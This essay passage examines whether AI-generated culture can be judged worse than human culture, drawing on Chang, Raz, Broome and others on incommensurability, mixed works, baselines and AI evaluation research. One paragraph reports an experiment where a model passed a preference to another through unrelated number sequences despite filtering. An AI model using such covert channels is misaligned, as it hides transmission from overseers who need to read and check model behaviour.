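Two things are incommensurable if no single scale of units measures the value of both, and incomparable if no comparison between them holds. As Chang argues in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, things can be incommensurable and still comparable. Nobody has a unit that measures both justice and mercy, yet a fair system of punishment clearly does more for a state's legitimacy than a traffic warden's merciful decision not to write a ticket. So if participation and beauty share no unit, the weighted averages above are meaningless, but one culture might still be better than the other.

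Chang also holds that every comparison needs a covering value, meaning the respect in which one thing is better or worse than another. A stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, though it can be longer or heavier. Likewise, we could compare the samurai code with the Protestant work ethic as ways to reduce a trade deficit, or as moral codes, and get different answers. On this view, "AI culture is worse" is incomplete until someone specifies the respect. The respect must also apply to both cultures. If an AI-to-AI culture has no children, it makes no sense to ask whether it brings them up better than we do, though we can ask how it affects our children.

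Someone might name "overall goodness as a culture" as the covering value. This raises a problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates with an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz. A person could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one. But a slight improvement doesn't seem to make the legal career better than the musical one, so the two apparently weren't equal either.

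We can apply the same test to cultures. Suppose that after long study neither human culture nor a rich AI-generated one seems better overall. We then add one excellent theatre to the human culture. If the two had been equally good, the theatre would put the human culture ahead, but most people would probably still be undecided.

Philosophers explain such cases differently, and what it means to call AI culture worse depends on the explanation. Donald Regan thinks that one option is always better than the other, worse, or equally good, and that in hard cases we are uncertain which. If he is right, AI culture may be worse even if nobody can tell. Chang replies that careful judges can have positive grounds for thinking that neither option is better, as when a hiring committee has read everything two candidates wrote and consulted the experts.

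John Broome thinks the problem is vagueness. "Good culture" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does, so that it is neither true nor false that the AI-generated culture is worse. People could make the claim true or false by defining a good culture more precisely, but their choice of definition would then decide the answer. Broome also argues that if such comparisons are vague, they cannot also be incommensurable in Raz's sense. He compares values to weights on a balance, where the slightest advantage tips the scales. Chang answers that this comparison applies only to values that have units.

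Raz concludes that the options are incomparable, so neither is worse than the other. Chang thinks that many such options are instead "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Both were obviously more creative than Talentlessi, an invented and very bad painter. She imagines a series of painters from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo, each slightly more creative than the last. Chang argues that if one painter in the series is comparable with Mozart, the next must be too, because such a small improvement can't make them incomparable. Michelangelo must therefore be comparable with Mozart on her view.

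A similar series could start with an AI culture that consisted of one advertisement repeated forever, which is plainly worse than ours, and improve it slightly at each step until it was as rich as anyone could want. If Chang is right, even that richest culture is comparable with ours. Her argument has critics, and it resembles the old puzzle in which adding one grain of sand never seems to turn a few grains into a heap, although adding enough grains does. But the series shows that human and AI culture can't be incomparable just because they are so different, since the repeated advertisement is also very different from our culture and is still plainly worse.

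The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz has suggested that two things are on a par when it is reasonable to prefer either. If a human culture and an AI-generated one were on a par, two people could reasonably disagree about which to live in. One such pair would refute the claim that AI culture is necessarily worse.

The explanation also affects how people should choose. *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice* (Boot, 2008) contrasts Raz, who thinks reason can't guide a choice between incomparable options, with Chang, who thinks it often can when the options are on a par. Chang warns that people who freely swap incomparable things can end up worse off. Someone might trade hot tea for coffee, and then the coffee for lukewarm tea, if neither tea seems better or worse than the coffee. In the same way, a society could swap its human culture for an AI-generated one, and later swap back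 to a human culture in which half the musicians had given up. Each swap might look acceptable, but the society would have lost those musicians for nothing. This could also happen if the two cultures were on a par.

### Whether there are two cultures to compare

Suppose a language model trained on thousands of ballads drafts a song for a wedding. The bride's cousin rewrites the second verse, the guests sing it at later weddings, and a video of it becomes training data for the next model. The song belongs to both human culture and AI-generated culture, and most new works may soon have similar histories.

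People's judgements also become a mixture of human and AI influences. Guilbeault and colleagues cite experiments by Glickman and Sharot in which small errors grew into larger biases as people repeatedly interacted with AI, and the participants didn't realise how much the AI had contributed. Someone comparing human and machine culture might therefore be unable to tell which of their standards came from people and which came from AI.

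How we classify mixed works, made by people and AI together, can decide which culture ranks higher. Suppose there are 100 songs. People wrote 30 of them alone, with an average score of 6, and AI systems wrote 20 alone, with an average of 5. The other 50 are mixed and average 7. If we count the mixed songs as human, human songs average 6.6 and AI songs 5. If we count them as AI songs, with every song's score unchanged, AI songs average 6.4 and human songs 6.

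Cultures that have mixed can still be compared in some ways. Critics compare English and French poetry, for example, even though English took many of its words from French. It also matters little that AI culture descends from human culture, since a pupil can surpass a teacher. But if AI systems keep needing new human work to learn from, a lasting culture generated purely by AI won't be an option. It would then make more sense to compare mixtures, such as a school where AI writes a tenth of the lessons and one where it writes nine-tenths.

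AI-to-AI culture might become more separate from human culture. Guilbeault and colleagues describe an experiment in which one model passed a preference to another through unrelated material, such as sequences of numbers, even after heavy filtering. A culture that spread this way would be easier to tell apart from ours but much harder for people to read, and therefore to judge.

### Worse than which human culture?

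The human side of the comparison could be today's culture, the best of the past, or what human culture would become without AI. Suppose the only criterion is the share of adults who regularly make music with other people, and that this share would be 30 per cent in the AI-generated culture of 2050.

| Human culture used for comparison | Adults who regularly make music together | AI-generated culture, at 30% |
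|---|---|---|
| Today's | 35% | Worse |
| The most musical period in history | 60% | Worse |
| 2050 without AI, if people keep giving up music | 25% | Better |
| 2050 without AI, if choirs become popular again | 40% | Worse |

All the rows use the same criterion, but the verdict changes with the human culture chosen for comparison. A government deciding whether to restrict AI needs to compare AI culture with the human culture of 2050, because a ban wouldn't keep culture as it is now. If Hanson is right about human cultural drift, that future could be considerably worse than the present. Someone who wants to know whether people have lost something should compare AI culture with today's. The best of past culture is useful for setting ambitions because it shows what people have managed.

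Comparisons with the past are also easy to bias by accident. Readers remember *Middlemarch* and forget thousands of dull Victorian novels, so they may compare a random AI novel with one of the best Victorian ones. Comparing only the best works from each culture can also mislead. If one novel in 1,000 is a masterpiece, a collection of 100 has about a 10 per cent chance of containing one, while a collection of 10,000 almost certainly does. The number of works alone could therefore make a young culture look inferior, and later make AI systems look superior.

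The future without AI is the hardest to estimate, because nobody will observe it once AI is everywhere. Guilbeault and colleagues add that the models researchers use to describe culture now also change it. For instance, a pollster finds a new group of like-minded voters, campaigns write messages for them, and the messages change what the group believes. They playfully call this an uncertainty principle, after Heisenberg's in physics, because more precise measurement goes with worse forecasts. Their case rests more on examples than on measured forecasting errors, but it is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know what the culture of 2050 would be like with or without AI.

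### How researchers judge AI's cultural output

Researchers who test AI systems seldom ask what good cultural output would be. In *AI as Entertainment*, Kommers and Holtzman (2026) sorted a selection of existing tests by whether they measured intelligence or culture, and whether they looked for benefits or harms. They count a test as cultural if it checks whether a system follows the norms of a situation or agrees with people's subjective judgements. The intelligence tests covered both benefits, such as answering expert questions, and harms, such as deceiving users, while the cultural tests almost entirely covered harms, such as prejudice. Even tests of moral reasoning usually check for departures from accepted standards, and nobody designs them to find an original moral thinker like Confucius.

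Kommers and Holtzman call their sorting a heuristic and expect counterexamples. If they are broadly right, though, much of the evidence from testing is one-sided. A test that records only faults can't show that AI culture is better than human culture, because the best possible result is finding no faults, and a blank page would get the same result. Human culture would also look terrible if we judged it only by its libels and racist jokes.

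Kommers and Holtzman want researchers to look for "thick entertainment", which helps people make sense of their lives and sometimes challenges them. They point to *Adolescence*, a 2025 television series about a 13-year-old accused of murder, as evidence that huge audiences will watch something difficult. A work may be thick if it leaves room for interpretation or requires some effort from its audience. Researchers could also ask people about a work long after they have seen it, since views and likes record only what they wanted at the time.

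Kommers and Holtzman discuss a weakness in their own proposal. A measure of meaning alone might rate the conspiracy theory QAnon highly, because it gave its followers a great deal of meaning. Stories tailored to each person could also leave a society with few stories in common. A good evaluation would therefore need to include truth and social effects, which brings back the problem of how to weigh different criteria. Kommers and Holtzman argue against simply letting people choose for themselves and no longer rating culture, because companies' algorithms already promote some works over others and declining to discuss quality leaves the decision to those companies.

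Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Hermeneutics*, doubt that any comprehensive test of cultural output is possible. They argue that a work has meaning only in a context and can have several valid readings, which often conflict. Asking for a single score is then like asking whether *Anna Karenina* is a better novel than *Jane Eyre*. People can answer, but their answers depend on the assumptions they bring to the books.

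Kommers and colleagues therefore want evaluators to follow exchanges over several turns, study people and AI systems together, and consider the cultural setting. One benchmark they cite contrasts the social norms of Chinese and American viewers of AI-generated videos. A joke that did well with one audience and badly with the other would get a separate result for each instead of a misleading average.

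Their argument concerns AI models, but it applies even more strongly to whole cultures, because a culture contains things as different as novels, prayers, recipes and laws. It is weaker for outcomes such as deaths and test scores, which judges can measure on a fixed scale. Judges have to use interpretation for questions such as whether a funeral song suits the mourners.

### Comparisons that could have an answer

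Chang writes that it is "silly and pointless" to rank Leonardo's *Mona Lisa* and Picasso's *Guernica* for beauty in the abstract. A curator with room for only one of them has a reason to compare them. Nobody has to choose between human and AI culture as a whole, but schools, publishers and families do choose between particular practices. Chang also notes that two values may be incomparable in general while some examples of them are easy to compare. A village could therefore compare its own choir with a machine's recordings even if the two cultures can't be ranked.

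Such a comparison should name a practice, a criterion, a beneficiary and a baseline.

| Practice | Criterion | Beneficiary | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tutors for fractions | Marks in an unaided exam six months later | Pupils aged 11 | The same hours with ordinary practice software |
| Condolence letters drafted by AI | Comfort that mourners report a year later | Mourners | What their friends would otherwise have sent, including nothing |
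| AI music for local films | Number of composers who can live from their work | Composers | What composers would have earned without AI |
| Machine translation of plays | Number of good plays a school can stage in its own language | Pupils and audiences | The translations that people would have made |
| AI agents that copy one another's habits | Harm to people outside the exchange | The public | Agents that learn only from their owners |

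Researchers could study the tutors by randomly assigning 40 classes to use either tutors or practice software. With a single criterion, they wouldn't have to decide how much weight to give each one. They also wouldn't have to decide which culture a mixed lesson belongs to, because the description of the practice specifies what the machine does. Other comparisons would be harder, especially the one about condolence letters, because mourners might feel differently about the letters once they learned that an AI had drafted them.

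Different comparisons may well give conflicting answers. AI music could leave fewer composers able to earn a living while machine translation gave schools more plays, and someone would have to decide which mattered more. But if the AI-assisted practice did worse in every comparison that people cared about, they could call it worse without agreeing on how much each comparison matters.

Small trials can miss effects that appear only when a practice becomes common. A trial in 40 classes wouldn't show what happens when every child in a country learns history from the same tutor and picks up the same mistakes. Studying one family wouldn't have explained foot-binding either, because it lasted as long as each family was watching what the others did. Researchers could compare whole towns or school systems instead, but they would need some that still didn't use AI. These will be harder to find as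 AI spreads, so researchers who want to make these comparisons later should start recording now how people sing, teach and write without it.
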